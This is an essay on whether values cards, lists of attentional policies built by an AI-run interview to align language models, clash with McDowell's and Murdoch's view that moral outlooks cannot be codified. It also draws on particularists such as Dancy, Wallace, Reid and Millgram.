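# Does Writing Values Down as Lists of Things to Attend To Codify What Cannot Be Codified?

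## What is a values card, and why might it conflict with an idea in moral philosophy?

A values card is a short written record of one value, with a title, a summary and a list of the things a person pays attention to when making choices based on that value. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the format so that AI developers could gather values from large numbers of people and train models to act on them. The format conflicts with an old idea in moral philosophy, which holds that a good person knows how to act by seeing what each situation calls for, and that no set of rules captures what such a person knows. If this is right, a list may be a poor way to record a value.

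Aristotle thought that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. Iris Murdoch and John McDowell took up this idea in the twentieth century. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) found it "quite implausible" that any reasonably adult moral outlook can be codified. To codify an outlook here means to state it in general sentences that someone could apply to new cases without further moral judgement.

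Most of the later debate depends on four terms. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. In an example from Väyrynen's *Reasons & Moral Principles*, a policy would be wrong because it would squeeze the worst-off still further. A principle is a general statement that explains why actions are right or wrong or guides people's actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that a guide can be useful even if applying it takes judgement. Particularism is the view that moral thought and judgement do not depend on "a suitable supply of moral principles", in Jonathan Dancy's formulation, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*. Generalism is the view that they do. Particularists differ in how much of a role they give principles, and McDowell tends not to call himself a particularist.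 One cautious version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, treats principles as at best "crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require".

### From choices to lists

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the fullest account of the cards in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Their main philosophical sources are Ruth Chang, who writes on how people compare values, and Charles Taylor, who in 1977 described values as a kind of language for evaluating options, for example as noble or drab. Following Taylor, they first define values as criteria used in choice that are "not merely instrumental". They cite neither Murdoch nor McDowell.

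That definition leaves open how an interviewer would find the criteria. To answer this, the paper draws on models of how people search through options. In these models, a chooser makes a series of small decisions, keeping one option and dropping another, and the chooser's attention follows the criteria in use. So an interviewer can ask what someone paid attention to and write down the answers.

They call each item on the resulting list an attentional policy, a criterion "that a person pays attention to when making a choice". Some attentional policies are also constitutive, meaning that they matter to the chooser beyond the choice itself because the chooser considers attending to them part of living well. Their final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

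In their example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend might look for a place that is open and that allows the intimacy they value in friendship. Both are criteria, and the first may well decide where the two friends eat. But only the second belongs on a values card, because it concerns something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", as the authors put it.

The line between the two kinds is less firm than it looks in the example. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is "a bit vague" and leave its defence to others. Under the definition, the difference also depends on how the chooser sees the criterion. Price is instrumental for most diners, but a person who sees thrift as part of a decent life could list it in good faith.

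### The "Honest Exchange" card

Honesty shows how the definition works, because people who all say they value it may attend to quite different things. One of the paper's sample cards bears the title "Honest Exchange". Its summary tells the holder to notice how their words "could be misinterpreted", to speak carefully and to invite the other person's view. Four attentional policies follow, each opening with a capitalised word or phrase:

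- First line: "PRECISE PHRASINGS of my message", so that "we can engage with my actual intended meaning".
- Second line: "DETAILS that paint a full picture" and that "do justice to the intricacies of the topic".
- Third line: "OPPORTUNITIES to acknowledge the limits of my own knowledge or perspective".
- Fourth line: "OPENINGS I can create for my conversation partner", so that the partner can "share their knowledge and experience".

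The paper prints two other honesty cards next to it. "Epistemic Humility" is about evidence. It lists doubts that arise from the limits of one's methods, humility at the edge of what one understands, the clarity of keeping facts apart from speculation, and the sense of purpose in revising a belief when counter-evidence turns up. "Embodied Authenticity" is about the speaker's body and sense of self. It lists sensations of openness or constriction, moments when words resonate or clash with an inner sense of truth, chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky, and a settled feeling when words and actions line up.

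Suppose a friend asks three people, one for each card, whether a new diet works. The holder of "Honest Exchange" makes sure the friend does not hear "it helped me" as "it will help you", and asks what the friend has already tried. The holder of "Epistemic Humility" explains how thin the studies are. The third person notices whether an encouraging answer feels true to say. All three are honest, but they may well give the friend different answers, and by the paper's definition they hold three different values.

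In a short talk on *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told the audience that the list of attentional policies was the important part of the card, and that they could ignore the title and description, which a language model generates. This matters for the philosophical question because the description of "Honest Exchange" is an instruction ("Speak carefully"), and anyone looking for rules could easily point to it. The four policies on the card, however, are noun phrases that name things to look for.

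### Why a list and not a word

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted something that developers could turn into a training objective, and they set three requirements for values used this way. People must be able to understand the values, and the values must be clear enough for someone to judge a language model's behaviour by them. There must also be a way to reconcile different people's values, which requires knowing when two people have the same one.

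Words such as "justice" or "family" do badly on all three. Two people can both endorse "justice" and mean different things, and neither has given a model much guidance. The paper reports the same weakness in Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which members of the public submit and vote on statements about how an AI should behave. The statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". A vote for one of these doesn't show which value the voter holds, or whether the next voter holds it too.

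A list of attentional policies is easier to compare than a word like "freedom". In the paper, two cards count as the same value only if people following either list would attend to exactly the same things. There are further conditions on detail and on whether each holder would accept the other's card. A list also makes it easier to check a model's replies. "Freedom" hardly helps anyone grade a reply to a woman who is considering an abortion. It is easier to grade the reply with a more specific criterion, and one criterion collected for the paper is whether the reply encourages her to make her own choice without pushing some other agenda.

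The requirement about judging behaviour brings the cards closest to what McDowell thought impossible. A single word codifies almost nothing, because whoever applies it has to decide nearly everything about what it requires. The cards are meant to settle some of this in advance. The paper describes attentional policies as "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid", and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier description of the method, promised that the cards would leave "little room for fuzziness or equivocation" about whether a model had used a value. A card becomes more like a code the more fully it meets this standard.

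Yet *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* partly supports the philosophers' distrust of rules. It criticises short constitutions of general principles for AI models, and argues that people who enter a new role, such as parent or doctor, meet moral challenges that are not applications of a "simple rule or calculus". Whoever reads a values card also still needs judgement. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong, argued that the choice of format mainly settles where to draw the boundary between deliberation that humans can read and the model's own "common sense", which they cannot. On that view, a card that says "precise phrasings" still relies on a reader who can tell a precise phrasing from a fussy one.

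### The interview and the 2024 results

When asked about their values, people usually offer goals, rules or slogans rather than things they attend to. The researchers therefore built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 to interview them. Each participant picked one of three contentious prompts that a user might send to ChatGPT and explained what the reply should take into account. The prompts came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

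The chatbot had four strategies for getting from an opinion to a list. It usually began by asking what the participant attends to when making similar choices guided by the value in question. If the answer was a slogan or a rule, it could ask what the participant pays attention to in deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to enable. If that failed, it could ask for a story about a time when the participant had lived by the value. If no story came to mind, it could ask about a role model and what that person would notice. The chatbot then checked that the policies it had found were constitutive. A second prompt produced the card, and the participant could ask for changes until satisfied.

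The 2024 paper gives results for 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant spent 15 minutes on the whole process, including the interview and comparing other people's cards. The paper reports that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had opened with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", and that 89.1% felt well represented by the process. A language model also rated how ideological each person's opening message was, and these ratings did not correlate with how well people later thought their values expressed what they cared about. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 distinct values, which they linked into a "moral graph" of judgements about which value is wiser in which context.

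### What recognition shows

These figures are good evidence that ordinary people can use the format and do not find the results alien. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted this because they hold that a target for training AI is legitimate only if the people it affects recognise and endorse its values. The figures are much weaker evidence that a card captures the value, because a person who reads four lines about themselves can fill in what the lines leave out, perhaps without noticing.

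This happened in one interview, which is printed in full in the paper. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Under questioning, they recalled a time when they had thought they were pregnant, and said that they now think of how others would feel, not only of themselves. They also mentioned consulting the Bible. GPT-4 then drafted a card called "Religious Adherence". It listed situations in which religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions in line with those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. The card left out other people's feelings and included "loyalty" and "blessing", words the participant had not used.

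Even so, the participant first responded "Yes exactly", but added that the person must be a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate the participant's faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, which is odd because the project aimed at a single model for everyone. The participant refused the card once, then accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". None of the card's four lines contains that limit, so the participant recognised the card but also knew something about when to apply it that the card does not record. A defender of the format could answer that a better interviewer would have added a fifth line, but a follower of McDowell would expect the longer card to be incomplete too.

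Participants also tended to recognize their values in cards written from other people's interviews. When a participant's new card closely matched one already in the database, the software showed them the existing card. Reportedly, 95% of participants felt that the card they ended up with after this merging represented them well. We would expect this result if people really do share values, but also if they accept any card that comes near enough.

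Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute had worried that the chatbot might "lead the witness", drawing people towards cards that did not reflect their true position or even planting false values in them. Its undated page *Our Tech* describes a double-check against this but doesn't measure how well the check works. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Institute's first report on the trial, from October 2023, says in a footnote that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and that when it doesn't, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. So a participant can sincerely recognise a card that has little to do with the opinion they came in with.

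Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related difficulty in *Full-Stack Alignment* about long dialogues between people and AI systems, because it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have reported themselves from model suggestions they simply accepted. They make this criticism of methods that record values as free text, and they present attentional policies as part of the remedy. But a language model drafts the cards too, so adding structure to the text does not by itself remove the difficulty.

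A stronger test would have a model, or a stranger, answer new questions using only the four lines of "Honest Exchange", then ask the card's owner whether the answers were honest in the way they meant. The Institute said in 2023 that it planned roughly this kind of test, and warned that people who endorse a card might not endorse a model trained to respond by it. Two years later, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether values in this format can reliably guide an AI agent "in ways users would endorse".

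## What did Murdoch and McDowell think could not be written down?

A stranger who had only the four lines of "Honest Exchange" would probably eventually give an answer that the card's owner rejected. McDowell offers a general reason to expect such failures, though he was writing about virtue and had no written format in mind. He thought that a good person's knowledge of how to act does not consist of general truths from which someone else could work out what to do. Iris Murdoch, whom he cites as an influence, objected instead that philosophers had reduced morality to choosing and had left out the work of seeing other people justly.

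### Kindness as a sensitivity

McDowell starts with the example of a kind person, who reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and does so because the situation requires it. So the person must be aware of the requirement on each occasion. He concludes that kindness involves "a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement", which he calls a sort of perceptual capacity. A lioness defending her cubs doesn't have it, because she acts from instinct. A kind person may have little to say about this sensitivity. They may not even have the concept of kindness, and may think of what they do simply as "the thing to do".

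The sensitivity has to take in more than other people's feelings. Suppose an action will upset one person, but another person has a right to it. Someone who only considered people's feelings would not do it, and would be wrong. McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue produces nothing but right conduct, so a truly kind person must also have the sensitivity we call fairness, and be able to tell when a right matters more than hurt feelings. Any two virtues can be relevant to the same situation in this way. He infers that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, and that we use words such as "kindness" and "fairness" to sort the results of a single sensitivity.

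Each values card records one value. If McDowell is right, a card for kindness could describe what acts of kindness tend to have in common, but it would leave out a kind person's ability to tell when sparing someone's feelings is wrong.

### The missing premise

One natural model of what a kind person knows is the practical syllogism, an idea from Aristotle. The major premise is a general truth about how to act, such as "one should comfort friends in trouble". The minor premise is a fact about the situation, such as "this friend is in trouble". A judgement about what to do then follows by deduction. If all of a good person's judgements fitted this model, their moral knowledge would consist of major premises, which we could in principle write out in full.

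The model needs premises that hold in every case, and McDowell doubts that anyone could supply them for a whole moral outlook. He says that however subtle a code's author is, applying the code mechanically would sooner or later give a result that seemed wrong even to the author. The friend may want to be left alone, or may have come to depend on being comforted. The author could add exceptions for both, but McDowell's claim implies that further cases would follow. He adds that the author need not have changed their mind. They may have thought the same thing all along and only now discover that the rule never expressed it.

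McDowell gives only a short argument for this large claim. He appeals to Aristotle and to what should seem plausible to "an unprejudiced eye", but he doesn't take any proposed code and show where it fails. He spends most of his effort explaining why readers resist the claim, which he blames on a prejudice about rationality. Acting rationally means being consistent, or doing the same thing in similar cases, and the prejudice is to suppose that only a general principle can determine what counts as "the same thing".

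### The pupil who writes 1004

McDowell tries to loosen the prejudice with an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* in which the principle could hardly be clearer. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008 and will not admit to a mistake.

Nothing before 1000 supports our wish to say that the pupil had never grasped the rule. Everything the pupil had written fits both the ordinary rule and the odd one, and so does the remark "Look, I'm adding 2 each time". The rest of us are in the same position, since each of us has only ever worked through a finite part of any series. If we picture understanding as a mental mechanism that turns out the right numbers like clockwork, we assume more than all our evidence shows. Looking inward doesn't help either, since the pupil could have said beforehand,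 with complete confidence, "I know in my own case that my behaviour will not come adrift."

McDowell thinks we are right to expect people to write 1002, but he wants to change our view of what this confidence rests on. He quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that people go on in the same way because they share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of what is similar to what else, and that nothing deeper guarantees it. McDowell thinks this idea gives people a kind of vertigo, and that they protect themselves from it with the "consoling myth" that rules are like rails, which keep us on course whatever we are like.

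The "add 2" example shows that even a perfect rule is useful only to people who already share a sense of how to go on. So nobody can dismiss moral judgement merely because it depends on a shared sense of what is similar to what. But the example does not show that moral outlooks are uncodifiable, because "add 2" is itself a perfectly good code, and McDowell accepts that we can set out a step in the series as a proof. Whether a moral outlook can be codified depends on what moral cases are like. Similarly, the need for a shared background is not by itself an objection to writing values down as a list, because people can teach arithmetic even though "add 2" also depends on a shared background.

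### "But don't you see?"

Unlike arithmetic, moral cases are ones people disagree about, and sometimes no argument ends the disagreement. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether it was cruel to tell their dying father the truth. One of them runs out of arguments and says, "But don't you see?" According to the prejudice about rationality, either she has a formula for cruelty that she has not yet put into words, and with enough ingenuity she could turn her case into a proof, or there is nothing to see and she is only deciding what to call the act.

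McDowell rejects both options. If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of how to go on, then her dependence on such a sense doesn't show that she is making things up. It is just easier to notice in her case, because the sisters share less than two people adding 2 do. He also thinks she can continue the discussion by describing what happened more skilfully, or by talking about the point of having a concept of cruelty at all. He counts these arguments as appeals to reason, though they fall short of proof. He adds that seeing a case rightly can take effort, and that some cases have no single right answer.

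McDowell makes similar allowances for teaching. Teachers show a pupil what to do in a few cases and say something about why, and the pupil goes on to new ones. He thinks that this kind of instruction, among people who already share a way of life, changes which similarities the pupil is sensitive to. He finds this simpler than supposing that the pupil has guessed a universal formula from the examples, since such a guess would be even more remarkable than the ability it is meant to explain.

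McDowell says that generalisations about how to live are "approximate at best", and that a teacher has to give examples with a sort of "and so on" that relies on "a hearer who has cottoned on". But he denies only that anyone could write the major premise down definitively. His view allows that writing can help the right reader, and a short list with examples could well do that.

### Which fact stands out

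If no general premise explains a good action, something else must. McDowell imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to comfort. A concern for one's friends and the knowledge that this friend needs comforting make the action intelligible. But the same concern and knowledge would also explain why someone went to the friend while believing they ought to be elsewhere. That still leaves unexplained why this concern, rather than another, moved the person.

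McDowell thinks that uncodifiability rules out filling the gap with a ranking of concerns fixed in advance, even one relative to types of situation. He turns instead to salience. The good person sees the friend's trouble as the fact to act on, and the facts that stand out to the good person in this way show their whole conception of how to live. To understand the person fully, we have to share their view of what stands out, or at least comprehend it.

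For McDowell, when one fact is salient to a virtuous person, the competing considerations are "silenced" rather than outweighed, and for the moment they are not reasons at all. A brave person who sees that courage requires facing a danger doesn't treat the risk as a reason to run away, even an outweighed one. McDowell allows in a footnote that the size of the risk matters earlier, when the question is whether courage requires facing it. So the person's view of the situation takes in all the relevant facts, and one of them stands out. McDowell offers no formula for how that fact comes to stand out, and he holds that no one could give one.

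### Murdoch on looking again

McDowell cites Murdoch when he remarks that selfish fantasy distorts our view of what matters. Her best-known example involves no decision about how to act. It comes from *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay published in The Yale Review and also in her book *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and sometimes rude. M behaves beautifully towards D throughout, and Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated or died, to keep outward behaviour out of the example altogether.

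M then tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous. "Let me look again," she says. Gradually she comes to see D as "not vulgar but refreshingly simple", and as spontaneous rather than undignified. Nothing in public has changed, but Murdoch wants to say that M has been morally active.

Murdoch rejects a picture of moral life that she finds in Stuart Hampshire and other philosophers of the time, in which a person surveys neutral facts and then chooses. She compares it to visiting a shop, where the customer inspects the goods objectively and picks some. She proposes attention instead, a term she takes from the French philosopher Simone Weil, meaning "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

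Murdoch had been working towards this since "Vision and Choice in Morality" (1956), where she argued that people can differ morally in how they see things as well as in what they choose. In a passage Widdows (2023) quotes from that paper, she writes that when we want to know what someone is like, we consider "something more elusive which may be called their total vision of life". Two people may differ in this way because one has a concept that the other lacks, not because they give different weights to the same considerations.

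M could write "her spontaneity" on a list of what she has learned about D, but Murdoch thinks that M's task has no end, because M's concepts change as she looks. A word can stay the same while our idea of it deepens, so our image of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty. Murdoch also thinks that the meaning of moral words depends heavily on who is using them and about whom. When M calls D "common", a listener needs to know both women to understand the remark fully. Murdoch has someone say, "I can't explain. You'd have to know her." For M, the word "spontaneity" would stand for a long effort of looking, but a stranger might take it as a polite way of saying that D has no manners.

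Murdoch still thinks words can help. She says that someone who knew D could help M by talking about D, much as an art critic can help us when we are looking at the same painting. Following Plato, she holds that words do not contain wisdom, but that words "said to particular individuals at particular times may occasion wisdom". A list for general use is not written for a particular individual or time, though a good reader may be able to supply both.

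Murdoch's account also has a gap, because she offers no test for telling a better way of seeing D from a merely more comfortable one. She probably thought that no such test exists. She admits that some people would say M is deluding herself, and that in real life it might be very hard to decide whether they were right. In the Yale Review essay, she warns that "a smart set of concepts may be a most efficient instrument of corruption".

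### Did Murdoch think that values are uncodifiable?

The rules Murdoch discusses at most length in The Yale Review are public rules for using words such as "red" and "decide", and the story of M and D is not about moral rules. She objects to the idea that these public rules settle everything about what goes on in a mind. But she accepts that a man trying to work out whether he feels repentance is subject to some of them, since "otherwise it would not be this investigation". She also accepts that for conventional purposes it is fairly easy to see what pattern a good action sets for others, but she says that in morals one cannot rest entirely at the conventional level.

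None of this amounts to McDowell's thesis, and one of Murdoch's remarks from 1956 seems to point away from any thesis so general. Banicki (2023) quotes her as saying that ethical theory should "remain at the level of differences" and should not try to get behind them to "a single form". Some people try to live by rules, and a philosopher who took this advice would have to describe those people's outlook as it is, without declaring beforehand that no outlook has a code.

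Millgram (2002), in *Murdoch, Practical Reasoning, and Particularism*, places Murdoch closer to the particularists. He reads her as having a theory of how people work out what to do. Most such theories start with a description of the situation and ask how to reach a decision from it. For Murdoch, he says, the hard part is getting the description right. For example, someone who thinks a man is aloof will be standoffish in return, but will naturally become more open once they see him as shy. Similarly, a whistleblower steps forward after redescribing an employer as recklessly endangering people.

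Millgram holds that this view presupposes particularism rather than entailing it. If considerations counted in the same way in every case, he argues, people could gradually build up a fairly stable checklist of the features that give reasons for action. Anyone could then describe a situation by noting which of those features were present. The work might be slow, but it would no longer be the hard part of deciding what to do. Since Murdoch thinks that describing the situation is the hard part, she must think that how considerations count changes from case to case.

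A values card looks rather like a piece of that checklist, so it matters whether the argument works. It seems too quick. Even if M had a stable list that included rudeness, and rudeness always counted against a person, she would still have to decide whether D is rude or spontaneous, and her jealousy would make "rude" the attractive answer. Murdoch could therefore hold that description is hard even if every consideration, correctly described, always counted the same way. She needs only the weaker claim that nobody can tick the items off mechanically. Millgram also points to passages in "Vision and Choice in Morality" where she endorses views close to particularism, so she may well have believed more than that.

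Millgram's reading of Murdoch leaves room for rules. Murdoch wrote that "true vision occasions right conduct", so once a description is right, the action follows. In that case, Millgram says, there is a rule that leads from the description to the action. But nobody can tell whether the description fits a situation just by checking off the features it mentions. So on this reading, a moral rule might be true and have no exceptions and still be useless to someone who cannot see when it applies. McDowell makes the stronger claim that nobody could write such a set of rules for a whole outlook.

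Millgram is less convinced by Murdoch's view that moral understanding moves towards "increasing privacy". He argues that good concepts are hard to find, so people who had to invent all their own would have very few when they needed them. They do better to borrow concepts, which they can only do if others share them. Yet a particularist expects ready-made concepts to have limits. If the particularists are right, he concludes, "much of the time we are bound to deliberate poorly". His case for borrowing is also a fair argument for having written lists, however imperfect, though he isn't discussing them.

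Millgram doubts that anyone could write a manual for describing situations well. Manuals suit tasks with a definite end, and the task Murdoch describes has none. People also can't pay attention just by deciding to. Readers drift away from a dull book even when they mean to concentrate, because attention follows interest and curiosity. For Millgram, the next problem is how to train interest and curiosity. A person might learn a list by heart and still fail to notice the things on it.

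### Objections to uncodifiability

Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, argues that McDowell's case against principles rests on a caricature of them as rules that people apply mechanically. The better defenders of principles never wanted such rules. A follower of Kant can use a general procedure to establish that we should be helpful, and still hold that it takes judgement and imagination to see what would be truly helpful in a particular situation and culture.

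McDowell can answer part of this. Principles that need moral judgement at every application are not a code in the relevant sense, so Wallace's Kantian can accept that moral outlooks are uncodifiable. McDowell and the Kantian would still disagree about whether a general principle provides the framework for all moral reasoning, and the number series example does not settle that question.

Wallace's second objection concerns scope. He agrees that one can doubt whether any general principle could specify a whole "conception of how to live", which covers everything that makes a life worth living. But morality can also mean something narrower, a set of constraints on what people may do in pursuit of the things they care about, and he sees no general reason why principles could not spell those out. This objection is more damaging than his first, because McDowell has no separate argument about constraints.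 It does little to defend values cards, though, since Klingefjord and colleagues define a value partly by what a person considers part of living well, and Wallace shares McDowell's doubts about codifying that.

McDowell's case for uncodifiability depends only partly on his special conception of virtue, in which the virtuous person has every virtue and feels no pull from the considerations that virtue has silenced. A critic might say that it depends on this conception entirely. No list could match such a person, the critic would argue, but perhaps someone could codify the outlook of an ordinary decent one. However, McDowell makes his claim about "any reasonably adult moral outlook", and a person of ordinary character can write a rule and then find that it gives the wrong result. His account of salience does depend on the special conception, because it depends on silencing. Someone who rejects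 silencing could still say that good people weigh considerations against each other without a formula for the weights.

Wallace suggests that McDowell's virtuous person, who does not rely on principles, is best understood as a kind of connoisseur. A wine expert can say what makes each bottle good without having a formula for good wine. In the same way, a driver may stop to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank but drive on when carrying a badly injured friend, and can point to the difference between the two cases.

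Wallace finds two difficulties with this picture, though he does not think they are decisive. First, we trust connoisseurs when they largely agree, but people who care about virtue now disagree widely about what it requires. Second, McDowell could reply that each moral community has its own connoisseurs, but then outsiders may be unable to grasp a community's reasons and may see no reason to care about them. Both difficulties give people a reason to want something in writing that outsiders can read and question, though neither shows that anyone could write a complete code.

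*Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions* (Reid 2018) raises another challenge, from within virtue ethics, by defending rules that have no exceptions. Reid argues that nobody can commit rape or genocide virtuously. As a test, he suggests asking whether we would need to know why someone did a thing before condemning it. We often would for killing, but not for child abuse. McDowell takes from Aristotle the idea that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, but Aristotle also names adultery and theft as actions that nobody can do well. Reid responds to invented cases in which an atrocity averts a catastrophe by saying that ethics should be about the world we live in, where such acts achieve no such good.

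McDowell does not discuss absolute prohibitions in his paper, but he could accept a list of them without giving up uncodifiability, because someone who obeyed every item might still know very little about how to live. Reid concedes that rules alone cannot describe virtuous agency and that some right actions are "irreducibly particular", meaning that no rule explains why they are right. Several of his prohibitions, such as those on bullying and corruption, also require judgement about what they cover. But he shows that a moral outlook can lack a complete code and still have parts that are quite rigid.

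Reid also thinks that people who are not yet fully virtuous should usually keep to a rule, because they are often short of time or information and are good at persuading themselves that their own case is an exception. Murdoch also worried that self-interest distorts judgement, but her remedy was to look again.

### Four things one might try to write down

The person who left the party could try to record what they know in four ways:

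- What to notice: whether a friend is in trouble.
- Which way it counts: a friend's trouble is a reason to go to them.
- Which consideration prevails: a friend's trouble matters more than a party.
- What to do: leave the party and go to your friend.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that general principles could state people's prima facie duties, such as the duty to keep a promise, which hold unless a more important duty conflicts with them. He did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes him as apparently a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty. In the party example, Ross could write down which way a friend's trouble counts but would leave it to judgement whether to go.

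McDowell's argument bears most directly on which consideration prevails. He says nobody can codify the step that brings a single fact into the foreground, and without that step no general instruction about what to do will be right every time. He says less about which way considerations count. Silencing implies that a danger which is normally a reason to run can sometimes be no reason at all, so a line listing it as always a reason would be wrong for the brave person. But he does not argue that a consideration can count in favour of what it normally counts against.

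McDowell's argument is weakest against a list of what to notice. "Virtue and Reason" does not rule out listing the kinds of fact that a good person takes in, provided that the reader understands an "and so on" at the end. McDowell gives reason to expect that such a list will be incomplete, which is a much weaker claim than that no one could write it. But if noticing a fact means seeing it as the one to act on, then noticing is what he calls the perception of salience, and his argument applies to it in full.

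Murdoch's argument bears most directly on what to notice, because she thinks our words for what is in front of us may be the wrong ones. M's first list would have had "her rudeness" on it. When M replaces this with "her spontaneity", the item counts for D instead of against her, because M now has a different consideration in view and not because the same one has changed direction. Murdoch has no separate argument about which consideration prevails or what to do. On Millgram's reading, she expects a better description to remove the conflict, so that someone torn between the brave act and the honest one will come to see that only the honest act is brave. Millgram doubts that such a description will always be available.

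Murdoch's argument, like McDowell's, allows people to write lists but gives them a reason to keep rewriting them. Wallace and Reid mainly defend written principles about what to do, and the clearest cases are about what not to do. Someone deciding between going to a party and helping a friend in trouble will usually find that such prohibitions permit both.

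## Can someone who rejects moral principles still use a checklist?

Jonathan Dancy, the British philosopher who has done most to develop particularism, argues that any consideration could count against what it normally supports, a claim McDowell did not make. If Dancy is right, a line on a values card may sometimes favor the wrong action, which is worse than being incomplete. Yet Dancy also wrote in *Moral Reasons* (1993) that moral principles can serve as a kind of checklist, which is probably the closest a leading particularist has come to recommending lists.

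### Reasons that change direction

Dancy holds that the same consideration can favour an action on one occasion, be irrelevant to it on another, and count against it on a third. He calls this view holism about reasons. In his entry on *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first illustrates it with an example about belief. If something looks red to someone, that is normally a reason for them to believe it is red. But if a drug has made red and blue trade places in their vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and it no longer supports "red" even weakly. Dancy sees no ground for thinking that moral reasons work differently. A law forbidding something is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life.

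Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows that some considerations count the same way every time, as *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry uses a funny remark to explain holists' terms. The humour of a remark can be a reason to make it. If the remark would also offend someone, the offence may be a defeater, which means the humour gives no reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A receptive audience is an enabler, because the humour gives a reason only if people will appreciate it. An unduly sombre mood can be an intensifier, which makes the humour a stronger reason, and an attenuator makes a reason weaker.

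In an interview with Richard Marshall, Dancy explains why he separates an enabler from the reason it enables. Suppose detectives find the gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to think him guilty. The fact that the gun does not look planted matters, because a planted gun would suggest that he was innocent. But that fact only allows the gun's location to count as evidence against the butler, and is not further evidence itself.

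Dancy uses this distinction against people who defend a principle by adding exceptions to it. He argues that the exceptions might never end, and that an added clause may describe only an enabler, which does not itself make anything wrong. Generalists answer that a code could cover enablers and defeaters too, and Dancy now accepts that holism does not entail particularism.

Millgram is more impressed by the examples than by the theory. Dancy borrows one from the explorer Wilfred Thesiger, who crossed the desert by camel. The hardships were part of Thesiger's reason for going, but only because there were no roads. If he could have gone by car, the journey would have been a "stunt". Millgram thinks that anyone who gets the knack can invent a similar case for almost any consideration. But he complains that calling reasons holistic only restates that such cases exist, without explaining why.

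### Three listeners

The second line of "Honest Exchange" lists "DETAILS that paint a full picture" and "do justice to" an intricate topic. Suppose a climber comes home from a trip on which a rope broke and his partner fell to his death. Three people ask him about it.

That a detail would give the coroner a fuller account of what happened is a reason to mention it. The coroner's task of finding the cause of death enables it to be a reason. The reason is stronger if other climbers are about to use the same make of rope, and weaker if the coroner has already examined the rope.

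At a party, a stranger asks the climber where he went this summer. The same details would give the stranger a full picture too, but that is no reason for the climber to go into them.

Then he visits his partner's widow. She asks only whether her husband was alone when he died, and says she does not want to hear more. The climber can truthfully tell her he was there. Adding further detail would be wrong because it would give her a fuller picture of the death, which she would have to live with.

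An atomist, who thinks that reasons always count the same way, can say that in the last case fuller detail still counts in favour of speaking, but the widow's pain counts more heavily against it. McKeever and Ridge's (2007) discussion of poker in *Turning on Default Reasons* suggests another way to resist a full reversal. They say that the reason to bluff is that it raises a player's expected winnings, and never that it deceives someone. By analogy, the climber's reason to stop would be the pain he would cause, not the fuller detail.

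The poker analogy may well explain why he should stop. But the atomist also has to say that there is still a reason to tell the widow more, and it is hard to see what that reason would be, since she has what she asked for. So the details are at least no longer a reason to speak, which is enough for holism.

Grammatically, the line on the card names something without asserting anything, so the widow's case cannot make it false. But Klingefjord and colleagues define an attentional policy as a criterion for making choices, and someone who always applied this one in the same direction would prefer the fuller of any two replies. If the line means that a fuller reply is always better, it is false in the widow's case. If it is a reminder to think about details, it is useful there, because the climber has to decide how much to tell her. Read that way, it leaves open whether the details count for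 or against speaking, except that "do justice to" suggests they count in favour, which is wrong in this case.

### Dancy's checklist

Dancy's account of principles in *Moral Reasons* fits the reading of the line as a reminder. Kuusela's *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles* (2021) explains the account and tries to improve it. Dancy suggests that a principle is a "reminder of the sort of importance that a property can have" when the circumstances suit. On this view, "lying is wrong" means that lying can count against an action, not that it always does or that every lie is wrong.

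Dancy says that principles of this kind work as a "sort of checklist" that helps people avoid missing a property relevant to a decision. They also "create order" in an otherwise "bewilderingly random list" by showing that some properties are generally more central than others. He thinks people can also use them to justify decisions. Someone who says that it is important to be honest is appealing to the importance of honesty in the present case, which can justify the honest course if nothing more important conflicts with it. He also holds that a person can learn a principle from a single case, real or imaginary, by seeing what a property can do there.

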